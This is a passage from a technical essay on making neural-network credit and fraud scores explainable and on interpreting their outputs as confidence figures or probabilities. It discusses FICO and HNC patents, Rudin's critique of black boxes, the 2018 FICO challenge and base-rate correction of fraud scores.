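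HNC's patents of the 1990s contain no such labels. Levey wrote even his general rules in terms of inputs, and the Falcon patent gives the hidden units no meaning. FICO has since tried to build networks whose hidden units people can name, by restricting what each unit connects to. Nalborski (2023) called the hidden layer a focus of "recent years" in *First-to-Saturate Principle for Consistent Explanations of Neural Networks*, slides for a talk on FICO's research. The company had then been selling neural networks for more than thirty years.

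### A score for each group of inputs

The patent by Fahner and Zoldi, which FICO filed in December 2016 and received in 2021, includes a design called Latent Explanations Neural Network Scoring, or LENNS. "Latent" refers to values that the network computes for itself. The design works as follows:

1. An expert sorts the inputs into groups with similar meanings. In the patent's drawing, five inputs form one group of three and one of two.
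2. Each input feeds its own small set of hidden units, which turn it into a curve.
3. A further set of hidden units combines the curves within each group into a single number, the group's part-score.
4. The score is a weighted sum of the part-scores.

Because the groups' part-scores are combined only in the final sum, a change in one has the same effect on the score whatever the others are. A table with one column per group can therefore show exactly what each group contributes to the sum. For credit, Fahner and Zoldi suggest groups for past repayment, current financial stress and social stability.

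The restriction can be costly if the expert separates inputs that belong together. Suppose an engineer puts today's spending and usual spending in different groups. Heavy spending today must then add the same amount to every customer's score. If the four cases from the first section are equally common, these are the scores that come closest to the original ones, by squared error:

| Customer | Spending today | Original score | Best score with separate groups |
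|---|---|---|---|
| Light spender | Average | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Light spender | Heavy | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Heavy spender | Average | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Heavy spender | Heavy | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The model has lost most of the information the original network captured about these customers. If both inputs were in one group, LENNS could reproduce the original scores, and the group could be called "spending compared with usual".

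Fahner and Zoldi acknowledge a trade-off between ranking customers well and explaining their scores, but they give no accuracy figures. They also see an advantage in not explaining how the inputs produce a part-score, since this makes the score harder to manipulate. A customer whose reason is "social stability" doesn't learn which input was responsible or how it affected the part-score. The expert supplies the name, but training only makes the part-score useful for predicting default, so it may be a poor measure of stability.

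### Hidden units with two inputs

Another FICO design lets training choose which inputs to combine. FICO's *Deep Dive*, an article on what the company calls interpretable latent features, describes a penalty on the weights. Instead of minimising the error alone, training minimises

error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Imagine a hidden unit with lines running to it from four inputs: cash advances, distance from home, the hour and the amount. Without the penalty, their best weights are 2.0, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose that moving any weight by d from its best value raises the error by d²/2, and that λ is 0.4. Keeping the hour's weight at 0.3 costs 0.12 in penalty, while removing it adds only 0.045 to the error, so training reduces it to zero. The amount disappears for the same reason. The two larger weights shrink to 1.6 and 1.1, where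 any further reduction would add more to the error than it saved.

Two lines remain, and an engineer can call the unit "cash advances far from home". The error rises by 0.21 as a result. HNC's engineers had used a similar penalty in 1992 to improve predictions on new cases. FICO uses it to make units readable, and also limits the number of inputs per unit, for instance to two.

If a unit still has too many inputs, FICO trains another small network to reproduce that unit's value, again with the penalty, and repeats this until every unit is within the limit. The finished network has more layers, and its later units combine the values of earlier ones. Joining ten inputs in pairs takes nine units in at least four layers, so the name of the last unit would have to summarise all the others. FICO says analysts, managers and regulators can easily understand the result. The article includes no test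 of this claim and no accuracy figures.

Nalborski's 2023 method relies on saturation, the flat part of a unit's curve. His units use the tanh function, which runs from −1 to 1, and he treats a unit as saturated beyond 0.95 in either direction. The program multiplies each input by its weight, ranks the products by size and adds them until the unit saturates. In one example, three inputs bring a unit to 0.956, and three more raise it only to 0.964. In another, a network with 144 inputs and 15 hidden units goes from 2,160 connections to about 100, with six to eight listed for each unit. (Some of the lists name the same input twice, so they may be illustrations and not the output of a trained network.)

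Nalborski compares the inputs left out to water poured on a soaked sponge, but the comparison fails when the next input would move the unit's value in the opposite direction. In one of his examples, the program ignores an input that contributes −0.8. If the inputs before it add up to 1.9, the unit's value is 0.96 without that input and 0.80 with it. The explanation still describes the network correctly, because the network ignores that input too, but the score no longer reflects the contrary evidence.

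*Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable*, a set of slides (Nalborski, 2025), uses sentences to describe what the hidden units mean. Each hidden unit has at most two inputs, or sometimes three. The program multiplies each input by its weight and classes the result as −1, 0 or 1, so two inputs give nine combinations, each with its own sentence. For example, a unit that combines unpaid debts sent to collection with the age of the customer's credit might produce "High # of collections >= $500 and low credit age". Six inputs would need 729 sentences, which is too many to write in practice.

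These sentences can still fail to describe what a unit responds to. In the two-input network, unit B responds to unusually light spending, and it reached 0.98 for the heavy spender who spent an average amount. Today's spending was exactly average, so its product and class are both 0. In Nalborski's example table, a combination of 0 and 1 gets a sentence about the second input only. The analyst would read "high usual spending", the same unhelpful reason that Levey's method gave. Someone who understood B would have to write a better sentence by hand.

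Nalborski also wants three or four hidden units to account for each score, because lenders give applicants only a few reasons. In his example, six units contribute 1.2, 2.3, 0.2, −0.9, −3.2 and 0.1. The three largest in absolute value add up to 0.3, but all six add up to −0.3, so explaining the score by those three alone would give it the wrong sign. He therefore changes the training so that a few units dominate each case. An issuer could check whether this worked by recomputing each score from the chosen units alone.

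### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that lenders, courts and hospitals should not use a model that needs a separate explanation. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model has a restricted form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a sum of points.

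**Readable models need not be less accurate.** Rudin finds that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well when the inputs already have clear meanings. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Her team gained more by reading the models and correcting the data. She also cites COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate on data from one Florida county.

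She also gives a general reason to expect this. Many different models often fit limited data almost equally well, and the larger that set of models is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. She presents this only as a likelihood, and the simple model may still be hard to find.

The blog post *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* (Skeptric, 2020) calls it hyperbole to claim that interpretable models always perform as well as black boxes. Rudin is more careful in her papers, where she allows that some uses may require a black box, though she had not encountered such a use. Her tutorial *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) rejects black boxes in high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary". Fahner and Zoldi had already claimed in their patent that complex models often rank customers better than simple linear ones. That is compatible with Rudin's view, because her alternatives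 to black boxes include models with curves and steps. FICO itself accepts that a credit score can predict very well without coming from a black box.

Rudin argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box, because if it were, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. This is a strong objection to LIME's fitted formulas, but not to the contributions Levey calculates by running the network itself.

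A correct explanation can leave out too much. Rudin shows heat maps of the parts of a photograph that influenced an image network. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost identical, so they don't explain why the network would choose one over the other. The same objection applies to Levey's method, because it makes overlapping signs of fraud look unimportant.

People can't combine a black box's output with what they know. The COMPAS score doesn't reflect how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't tell whether to adjust the score, or by how much. A fraud analyst who learns by telephone that a customer is travelling has the same problem, but could reduce it by changing the relevant inputs and scoring the account again.

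Complicated models are more prone to data-entry mistakes. If clerks enter 130 factors on each form and get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of the forms contain at least one error. This matters less for Falcon, whose inputs come from the issuer's own records.

Rudin proposes that the law forbid black boxes for some high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She accepts that companies would lose income from models that anyone could copy, and suggests paying developers a lump sum. She answers the objection that readable models take more work by arguing that a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time.

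Another objection is that people can cheat a model they understand. Rudin replies that this is a sign of bad design, since a person who raises their score under a good credit model should also have become a better borrower. This reply doesn't work for card fraud, because a thief who learns to make three small purchases instead of one large one to attract less attention is still committing fraud. An issuer could, however, let its analysts read a model while keeping it secret from everyone else.

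Rudin limits her argument to high-stakes decisions. A high fraud score often leads to a phone call or a refused purchase, which the issuer can correct the same day, so the case for a readable model is weaker in fraud detection than in mortgage decisions.

### The challenge of 2018

FICO, with Google and five universities, tested the question on loans by releasing data on about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home. It invited researchers to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Each application had 23 inputs, and about half the borrowers fell behind.

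The contest brief, as quoted in OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023), calls for models with "both high accuracy and explainability". It also discusses explanations of a trained model, but it doesn't require a black box. Rudin, however, says the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, because they believed that accuracy required one. Some people at FICO already knew of an alternative, since Fahner and Zoldi had applied for their patent a year before the contest opened.

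*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes the interpretable model that Rudin's team entered. The model has much in common with LENNS. The team divided the 23 inputs into ten named groups, and the model estimates the risk from each group, then combines the ten estimates. It scores inputs in steps. For an outside risk rating, where higher is better, an applicant gets 0.782 points for being below 64, another 0.748 for being below 71, and so on. Points for these steps can't be negative, so a worse rating never lowers the estimated risk. Unlike LENNS, the model shows the user every calculation it makes, but it doesn't show how the outside rating, itself a summary of other risk markers, was calculated.

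Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) made a later and fuller comparison in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. They trained each model on nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. Ranking quality in the table is the chance that the model rates a borrower who fell behind as riskier than one who didn't.

| Model | Accuracy | Ranking quality |
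|---|---|---|
| Duke's model, ten groups | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Duke's model without groups | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| Fully connected network, stepped inputs | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression, stepped inputs | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Fully connected network, original inputs | 68.4% | 0.750 |

Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy on these data. Its lead over the fully connected network is small, given that each model's accuracy varied by about two percentage points between rounds, and the comparison comes from the team that built Duke's model. The steps made far more difference, raising the network's accuracy by 4.7 points. Part of this gain may be due to missing values, which the original data record as −7, −8 or −9. The stepped version marks them separately, whereas a network that uses them as ordinary numbers treats them as very low values.

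The second row shows that the hidden layer also added almost nothing, so combinations of inputs from different groups evidently matter little for these loans. In card fraud, however, the contrast between today's spending and usual spending may matter a great deal. The result therefore supports Rudin's first premise for credit but is weak evidence about Falcon.

The reasons a readable model gives also need to be chosen carefully. For one applicant with an estimated risk of 95.2%, the Duke display lists four main factors. The third is an average credit history of 48 months or less, and the fourth is one of 69 months or less. Anyone who meets the third condition also meets the fourth, so the display gives the applicant the same reason twice.

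DQINDIA's *FICO Announces Winners of Inaugural xML Challenge* reports that the main prize went to three researchers at IBM, whose explanations scored highest for usefulness to a data scientist and the time they took to read. Duke received a separate award for its transparent model and display. IBM's entry was a set of rules, which was 71.1% accurate in the Duke team's tests, so the judges honoured two models that people could read directly. A vice president of FICO nevertheless concluded that the winners had shown that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable".

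### Features inside language models

FICO and Duke restricted their networks so that people could name the hidden units. Researchers who study large language models usually start with a finished network, in which a single hidden unit may respond to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a second network to imitate a language model's hidden layers. The second network has far more units, but only a few are active at once. The researchers call these units features and name them by reading the texts that activate them. For a given question, they then trace how the active features influence one another and the answer, a chain of influence called a circuit.

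In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Texas became active before the model produced the answer, Austin. To check this, they replaced those features with ones for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. An engineer can test a fraud network in a similar way. Setting unit A to zero lowers the light spender's score from 0.73 to 0.05, which confirms that A affects the score but not that its name is right. The California test is stronger because the researchers used the features' names to predict the new answer.

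Rudin's second premise applies here, since the traced circuit is partly a product of the imitation. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the questions they tried. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took an approach closer to FICO's and trained small language models with most weights held at zero. The circuits were smaller and easier to read, but at a given size the sparser models performed worse.

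A list of the most influential words in the question about Dallas might include "capital" and "Dallas". It couldn't include "Texas", an intermediate step that isn't in the question and that only the circuit reveals. The inputs to a fraud network are facts about the account, and an analyst deciding whether to call the customer needs to know which of them to check, but an engineer trying to predict how the network will treat a new kind of fraud needs to know what its hidden units compute.

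## Decisiveness and certainty as measures of confidence

An analyst who knows why an account scored high still has to judge how far to rely on the decision, so Levey's program attaches two percentages to each decision. Decisiveness measures how far the output lies from the decision threshold. Certainty measures how close the output bounds come to making the decision a conclusion, meaning a decision that no unknown input could reverse. A decision can have high decisiveness and low certainty, or the reverse, even though the two words mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English.

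### The two formulas

Let T be the threshold, and let L and U be the lowest and highest values that the output unit can produce. The formulas in Levey's European application, each multiplied by 100 to give a percentage, are these:

| Measure | Output above the threshold | Output below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | (output − T) / (U − T) | (T − output) / (T − L) |
| Certainty | (lower bound − L) / (T − L) | (U − upper bound) / (U − T) |

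If the decision is already a conclusion, the program sets certainty to 100%.

The two-input network from the first section has outputs between 0 and 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a customer has spent heavily today, but the issuer has no record of the customer's usual spending. The program puts in the average and gets a score of 0.692. If usual spending may lie up to two standard deviations from the average, the lower bound is 0.127. Decisiveness is then 0.192/0.5, or 38%, and certainty is 0.127/0.5, or 25%. The issuer might next find out what the customer usually spends:

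| Usual spending | Score | Decision | Decisiveness | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.69 | Flag | 38% | 25% |
| Light | 0.73 | Flag | 45% | 100% |
| Heavy | 0.17 | Pass | 65% | 100% |

Either answer raises certainty to 100%, but one reverses the decision. Levey imagines a doctor using decisiveness to see how clearly the program favours one diagnosis over the others, and certainty to see whether more tests might change that diagnosis.

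For a choice among several answers, decisiveness is the gap between the two highest outputs, divided by the whole scale, U − L. Certainty compares the winner's lower bound with the highest upper bound among the other answers:

certainty = 1 + (winner's lower bound − highest rival upper bound) / (U − L)

Suppose a network classifies accounts as genuine, stolen or counterfeit, with each output on a scale from −1 to 1. If the two highest outputs are 0.5 and 0.3, decisiveness is 10%. If the highest output could fall to 0.2 and another could rise to 0.6, certainty is 80%, although the two could still change order.

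### The loan once more

Levey gives both percentages for his loan applicant, once with 11 of the 13 inputs known and once with only the eight from the credit report. He doesn't state the threshold. The network's outputs run from −1 to 1, and he trained it with 1 for applicants who repaid and −1 for those who defaulted, so 0 is the natural assumption. The percentages then translate as follows:

| Known inputs | Decisiveness | Output | Certainty | Lower bound |
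|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 13.4% | 0.134 | 100% | Above 0 |
| 8 | 10.1% | 0.101 | 47.4% | −0.526 |

When the number of bank cards, the applicant's age and the time at the current address were missing, the program replaced them with averages, so the output fell by only 0.033. The lower bound fell by more than 0.5, because it is calculated from the worst possible values of everything unknown. Certainty therefore dropped by half, while decisiveness hardly changed.

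Levey's list of scaled contributions does not give the change in output that a contribution of 100 represents, but these figures allow a rough estimate. The three inputs had scaled contributions of 18.8, 5.1 and 13.6, or 37.5 in total, and removing all three lowered the output by 0.033. If their effects add up, a contribution of 100 corresponds to about 0.09. By this estimate, even if the most important input, the number of new accounts, had been unknown, the output would still have been about 0.05, enough for approval. The estimate is rough because effects rarely add up exactly in a network with hidden units.

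Levey mentions that decisiveness was usually below 40% for the applicants in his test data. The network's outputs were seldom close to 1 or −1, the values on which he had trained it. An approval with a decisiveness of 13.4% might well make a loan officer hesitate, but it was less unusual than it looks. A user therefore needs to know the usual range for a particular network before interpreting the percentage.

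Decisiveness also depends on the threshold, because it measures a score's distance from the threshold as a percentage of the range on that side. If an issuer flags only accounts that score above 0.9, scores of 0.95 and 0.45 both have a decisiveness of 50%, although the first is 0.05 from the threshold and the second is 0.45 from it.

### Certain and wrong

When every input is known, the upper and lower bounds both equal the output, so certainty is 100% by definition. For example, the network gave the light spender who was buying furniture a score of 0.73 and flagged the account, with a decisiveness of 45% and a certainty of 100%, although the customer was genuine. The certainty was correct in Levey's sense because no input was missing, but it was not evidence that a thief had the card.

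There is better reason to link decisiveness to errors, since a well-trained network usually makes more mistakes near the threshold than far from it. An analyst could therefore reasonably give more weight to the more decisive of two decisions. But a decisiveness of 45% doesn't mean that 45% of such decisions are right, and a decision at 0% may be right half the time or more. Levey could have tested the connection by sorting his test applicants by decisiveness and counting the wrong decisions in each group, but he reports no such count.

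Neither measure indicates whether an account is unlike any in the training data. Suppose a customer's usual spending and today's spending are both ten standard deviations above average, as might happen if a company bought its stock on a personal card. Today's spending is then normal for this customer. When both inputs were two standard deviations above average, the network passed the account with a score of 0.17. At ten, the score is 0.79, and the network flags the account with a decisiveness of 59% and a certainty of 100%. Its decisiveness is higher than it was for the light spender, although the training data may have included no customer like this one.

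In the 1990s, *Error Estimation by Series Association for Neural Network Systems* described a more direct way to deal with error, in which a second network uses the main network's inputs and output to learn to predict that network's error. The paper's test problems included fault diagnosis in a nuclear power plant. An issuer could have trained such a second network on accounts with known outcomes, and the network might have learned that large furniture purchases often cause false alarms. Like the main network, it would have had difficulty with types of customer or fraud that were in neither network's training data.

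### Certainty is not the chance of keeping the decision

Levey says that certainty tells a doctor how likely the decision is to stay the same after further tests. One claim in the European application even calls it "the probability that the output decision will not be reversed". The formula doesn't support this, because it contains only distances and no information about how common the various values of the unknown inputs are.

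The customer with unknown usual spending had a certainty of 25%. The network would keep the account flagged if usual spending were less than about 0.96 standard deviations above average. If usual spending follows a bell curve and is unrelated to today's spending, 83% of such customers would stay flagged. But people who spend heavily today often spend heavily in general. If their usual spending averaged 1.5 standard deviations above the overall average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the same scale, only 14% would stay flagged, and the certainty would still be 25%.

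Certainty also depends on the range that the user allows for unknown inputs:

| Allowed distance from the average, in standard deviations | Lower bound | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 0.269 | 54% |
| 1 | 0.481 | 96% |
| 0.9 | 0.519 | 100% |

A user who narrows the range from 2 to 0.9 turns a doubtful decision into a conclusion without learning anything about the customer. Bounds that are wider than necessary lower the certainty. With the range at 2, exact bounds would give a certainty of 35% instead of 25%, and with dozens of unknown inputs, certainty could be close to zero for nearly every decision.

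Levey's claim on certainty in the granted US patent no longer uses the word "probability". It accurately describes certainty as a measure of how close the bounds are to the condition for a conclusion. The explanation about the doctor remained unchanged. Decisiveness lost the separate claim it had in the European application. The search report on that application seems to treat Gallant's 1988 article as a serious obstacle to the decisiveness claim, but only as background to the certainty claim. Measuring the distance from a threshold was hardly new, but a percentage based on output bounds may have been new.

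### Choosing which fact to find next

When certainty is low, the user needs to know which missing fact to look for. Levey's program ranks the missing inputs by influence, as in the earlier loan example. To measure an input's influence, the program tries several values for it and averages the size of the resulting changes in the output. It tries a low and a high value for a numeric input, and every possible value for a yes-or-no input or a category.

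Levey expects a user who follows such a list to need fewer additional facts to reach a conclusion. In his own example, however, the program reached its conclusion after learning the facts ranked first, fourth and fifth (number of bank cards, age and time at the current address), while those ranked second and third (time in the present job and number of retail accounts) were still missing. A user who followed the list might have needed only two facts instead of three, but Levey doesn't report the intermediate results. He notes that an input's influence depends on what the program already knows, so the user should run the ranking again after each answer.

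A more basic weakness of the ranking is that influence measures how much the output moves in either direction, while a conclusion depends on the bounds. Suppose an account scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.5, and two facts are missing.

| Missing fact | Score if low or "no" | Score if high or "yes" | Average change | Could reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant's past fraud rate | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.20 | No |
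| Customer told the bank of a trip | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.10 | Yes |

Levey's program would advise the analyst to ask for the merchant's fraud rate, although either answer leaves the account flagged. The question about the trip is the useful one for deciding whether to stop the card.

The average also gives every test value equal weight. Suppose an unknown input records whether the police have found the customer's card in a thief's possession. A "yes" would move the score by 0.40 and a "no" by 0.02, so the input's influence is 0.21. But if the answer is "no" for 99 customers in 100, the expected movement is 0.024. A program that weighted each answer by its frequency would rank this question much lower. The issuer could have estimated those frequencies from the same past cases that trained the network.

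### Two ways to attach confidence to MACIE

Gallant worked on the same problem for his system MACIE. In a July 1990 conference paper listed in Levey's US patent, he and a colleague added confidence measurements to the system, proposing two approaches.

One way to measure confidence is to train several networks for the same task and compare their outputs. If nine out of ten networks diagnose a disease, the doctor has reason to be more confident than if they had split six to four. The justification can be given a similar measure, since a rule that holds in nine networks deserves more trust than a rule that holds in one.

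This approach can detect a kind of doubt that Levey's measures miss. Networks trained on the same examples tend to agree on familiar cases, but they may differ widely on a customer who spends ten standard deviations above average, because the examples did little to determine their answers there. With every input known, Levey's program would report a certainty of 100% for each network, even if half of them flagged the account and half passed it. The networks can also all make the same mistake. If furniture purchases in the training data look like theft, all ten will probably flag the furniture buyer.

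The other approach is a mathematical argument about a single network. MACIE draws a conclusion only when the missing answers can't change it, so the conclusion matches the one the network would have reached with full information. Gallant showed that under certain standard probability models the two deserve the same confidence. One of these models is Leslie Valiant's theory of learning, which guarantees a low error rate on new cases drawn from the same mix as the training examples, whatever that mix is.

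In the imaginary lemonade factory of Gallant's earlier paper, the network was right in about 81% of test examples. Over 1,000 faults, it would be right about 810 times, and reading fewer gauges would not change that number if MACIE always read enough of them to reach a conclusion. But the 81% is an average. MACIE might diagnose 400 faults early and get 360 of them right (90%), then get 450 of the other 600 right (75%). To know how far to trust the early conclusions, a user has to count their errors separately.

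By the same reasoning, Levey's 100% certainty means that the network would have made the same loan decision with all 13 inputs as it did with 11, if the true values of the missing inputs lie in the ranges that the program allowed. In that case, the network's error rate with complete information matters far more to the lender than the certainty figure, but Levey doesn't report that error rate.

Gallant could easily measure such an error rate because he generated his examples from models of the machine and of the noise in its gauges, so he could produce as many test cases as he wanted. An issuer has no comparable model of thieves, so it can only count errors on past fraud, and that count becomes less reliable as thieves change their methods.

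### Whether Falcon used the measures

The evidence that Levey's confidence measures were used in card fraud detection is weak. Gopinathan and colleagues incorporate his whole patent application by reference, so its account of decisiveness and certainty legally counts as part of their patent. But their description of Falcon mentions neither measure, and neither do the first 24 of their patent's 38 claims. Falcon outputs a score and reason codes, and the analyst's screens have no field for a confidence figure.

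The patent also lists the program's main functions. One calculates the score, another finds the three highest reasons for it, and a third recognises missing values in the data, but none computes output bounds.

HNC could have added certainty without collecting more data, because the files that define a Falcon network already record the input ranges needed to calculate the bounds. The omission may reflect how little most analysts would have learned from either measure. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1,000 and the cutoff is 700. Scores of 760 and 900 then have a decisiveness of 20% and 67%, but an analyst who sees the scores and the cutoff already knows which account is further above it. Certainty would be 100% for every account with complete data.

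New accounts are the likely exception. If a customer has no spending history, Falcon may have to replace many inputs with averages. In the two-input network, a new customer who spends heavily gets a score of 0.69, the same as an established customer whose usual spending is average. The analyst can't tell from the score whether the figure for usual spending came from six months of records or was filled in with an average. Certainty would be 25% for the new customer and 100% for the established one. Falcon had a partial substitute, since Gopinathan and colleagues list the age of the customer's profile among the variables that a network might use. A network with this input could learn to score new accounts differently, but the analyst would still see only the score.

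Falcon records its own detection and false-positive rates, which show whether the system as a whole is making too many mistakes. Neither of Levey's measures can show this. However, Falcon's rates are the same for every flagged account.

The measures probably reached customers of HNC's earlier product KnowledgeNet, although Levey's US patent doesn't specify which parts of his invention users saw. The patent lists a KnowledgeNet brochure from January 1991 and a manual for release 2.11 from September of that year. The manual would be the best place to check whether both percentages appeared on the screen. The patents don't specify whether any installed version of Falcon calculated certainty for accounts with missing data. They also don't report a test of whether people made better decisions when shown either figure.

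## Whether a fraud score is a probability

Levey's decisiveness and certainty describe only a network's output, whereas a probability of fraud measures how often similar accounts turn out to be fraudulent. If a score of 0.2 is a probability, about 20 of every 100 accounts that receive it should be fraudulent. Gopinathan and colleagues write that their system can "estimate a probability of fraud for each transaction". By 1991, researchers had shown that a network's output can be such an estimate, but under conditions that HNC's training procedure didn't meet.

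### Why a network's output can be a probability

Suppose 100 past accounts have identical inputs, and 20 of them were fraudulent. The network has to give all 100 the same output, y, although the right answer is 1 for the frauds and 0 for the others. The total squared error is

20(1 − y)² + 80y²

When 100 accounts have identical inputs and 20 of them are fraudulent, a network must give them all the same score, y. If the target is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise, the total squared error is 20(1 − y)² + 80y². This is 20 if y is 0, 25 if y is 0.5, and 16 if y is 0.2, which is the lowest it can be. In general, if a share p of such accounts is fraudulent, the average squared error is (y − p)² + p(1 − p). The network can't change the last term, so training reduces the error by moving y towards p.

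Richard and Lippmann (1991) proved in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities* that a network's outputs can estimate the probability of each class given the inputs, for any number of classes. The result for two classes had been in a textbook since 1973, but they found that many engineers still expected outputs close to 0 or 1 and took values in between as a sign of poor training. An output of 0.2 may simply mean that some fraudulent and genuine accounts have similar inputs.

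They also proved the result for cross-entropy, an error measure based on the logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual outcome. The result doesn't hold for some other measures. If training minimised the absolute difference between output and answer, the total for the 100 accounts would be 20(1 − y) + 80y, which is lowest when y is 0, so the network would learn to classify all of them as genuine.

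The proofs assume unlimited data, a network flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, and training that finds the lowest error. To test what happens when these conditions aren't fully met, Richard and Lippmann trained networks on artificial data with one input and known probabilities. With 24 hidden units and 4,000 examples of each class, a backpropagation network followed the true probabilities closely. The estimates got worse with 1,000 examples per class, or with only four hidden units. They were worst for input values that rarely occurred in the training data, because mistakes there added little to the total error.

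HNC trained its networks with squared error, which is a suitable measure for estimating probabilities. But it also used a penalty on the weights, which tends to pull extreme outputs towards the middle. Fitting noise in the data tends to push outputs towards the extremes, so the penalty could have made the probabilities better or worse.

### Ten genuine accounts for every fraudulent one

The proofs also assume that the training data contain the same share of fraud as the accounts the network will score. HNC's training data had a much higher share, about one fraud for every ten good accounts, because HNC found that networks trained better that way.

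Suppose an issuer has a million accounts and thieves are using 1,000 of them. This base rate of one in 1,000 is an illustration, although Brause, Langsdorf and Hepp's *Neural Data Mining for Credit Card Fraud Detection* gives the same rate for transactions. The training sample contains all 1,000 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 of the 999,000 good ones, or about one good account in 100. If 100 accounts in the sample get an output of 0.5, and the network is accurate, 50 of them are fraudulent and 50 are good. But each good account in the sample represents 99.9 of the issuer's good accounts. Among all the issuer's accounts, 50 fraudulent and 4,995 good ones therefore get the same output, so the probability of fraud is about 1%.

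The general correction uses odds, which are the probability of fraud divided by the probability of no fraud. By Bayes' rule, the odds for an account are the odds in the whole population multiplied by a ratio, which is how much more common the account's inputs are among frauds than among good accounts. Random sampling within each group changes the population odds but leaves that ratio alone. So

odds in use = odds from the network × (odds of fraud in use ÷ odds of fraud in the training data)

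An output of 0.5 means odds of 1. The correction multiplies this by (1/999) ÷ (1/10), or 0.0100, which gives a probability of 0.99%. Other outputs and a lower base rate give these results:

| Network output | Probability if 1 account in 1,000 is fraudulent | Probability if 1 in 10,000 is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.99% | 0.10% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% |
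| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

The furniture buyer in the earlier example scored 0.73. If the network had been trained on a sample like HNC's, that score would mean a 2.6% chance of fraud.

Richard and Lippmann describe an equivalent correction and note that it doesn't require retraining. The issuer needs only the share of fraud among its accounts, which it can calculate. HNC's patents don't include this correction between the network's output and the fraud score.

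For many purposes HNC didn't need a probability. The correction never changes the order of two accounts, so an issuer that reviews the 500 highest scores each day will choose the same 500 with or without it. The correction matters when the issuer weighs costs. Suppose a phone call costs $4 and saves $400 if the account is fraudulent. A call is then worthwhile if the probability of fraud is above 1%, which corresponds to an output of about 0.5. An issuer that treated the output as the probability would call every customer who scored above 0.01. Only about one account in 10,000 at that score is fraudulent, so the issuer would spend about $40,000 on calls to those accounts for every $400 it saved.

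Correcting the output of a real Falcon network would also require more than the ten-to-one ratio. HNC Software describes a further step that samples account-days, each being one day of activity on one account. The program keeps the first two days of each fraud and adds randomly chosen good account-days until it has 25,000 in total. If 1,000 frauds supply 2,000 account-days, there are 11.5 good ones for each fraudulent one, but if 5,000 frauds supply 10,000, there are 1.5. If one account-day in 1,000 is fraudulent in actual use, an output of 0.5 would correspond to a 1.1% probability of fraud in the first case and 0.15% in the second.

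Leaving out the later days of each fraud makes sense because an issuer wants to catch thieves early. But the sample then isn't a random selection of fraudulent days, so the base rate in the formula has to be the share of account-days that fall on the first or second day of a fraud.

In HNC's cascade, a second network rescores the accounts that the first one scored highly. If both networks learned from the same sample, the same correction applies to both, because the first network's cutoff raises the odds of fraud among the remaining accounts by the same factor in the training sample and in actual use.

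### Checking the probabilities against outcomes

Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. An issuer can check this by grouping accounts with similar stated probabilities and counting the frauds in each group. If 20,000 accounts had a stated probability of about 1%, roughly 200 should turn out to be fraudulent. If 400 do, the issuer can then report 2% for such accounts without changing the network.

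Richard and Lippmann suggest a quicker check, comparing the average output for a class with that class's actual share of the data. In a sample with ten good accounts per fraud, the fraud outputs should average about 0.09. After correction, the average over all the issuer's accounts should be 0.001. A model that gives every account a fraud probability of 0.1% passes this check and is perfectly calibrated, but it's useless for finding fraud because it doesn't rank any account above another. Calibration and ranking therefore need separate tests.

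Fraud is so rare that the number of cases in a group of accounts is often small. In a group of 500 accounts with a stated probability of 1%, the issuer should expect five frauds, but could easily find two or nine by chance. It can also take weeks to learn which accounts had fraud.

Fraud also changes over time. If thieves use the same methods on twice as many accounts, the issuer can update the base rate in the formula, and the probability of fraud for an output of 0.9 rises from 8.3% to 15%. But if thieves start making purchases that resemble ordinary shopping, the relationship between inputs and fraud changes. Updating the base rate can't correct for this, so the issuer has to retrain the network on recent cases.

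### Imprecise estimates and unfamiliar accounts

A calibrated model can still give a poor estimate for a particular account. Suppose it gives two accounts a probability of 20%, one because 80 of 400 similar past accounts were fraudulent, and the other because 5 of 25 were. The first estimate is much more precise. For a third account, the training data may contain nothing similar.

Leonard, Kramer and Ungar addressed both problems in *A neural network architecture that computes its own reliability* (1992), which came out of chemical engineering. Each hidden unit in their network has a centre, a point among the training cases. The unit's value is

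e^(−d²/σ²)

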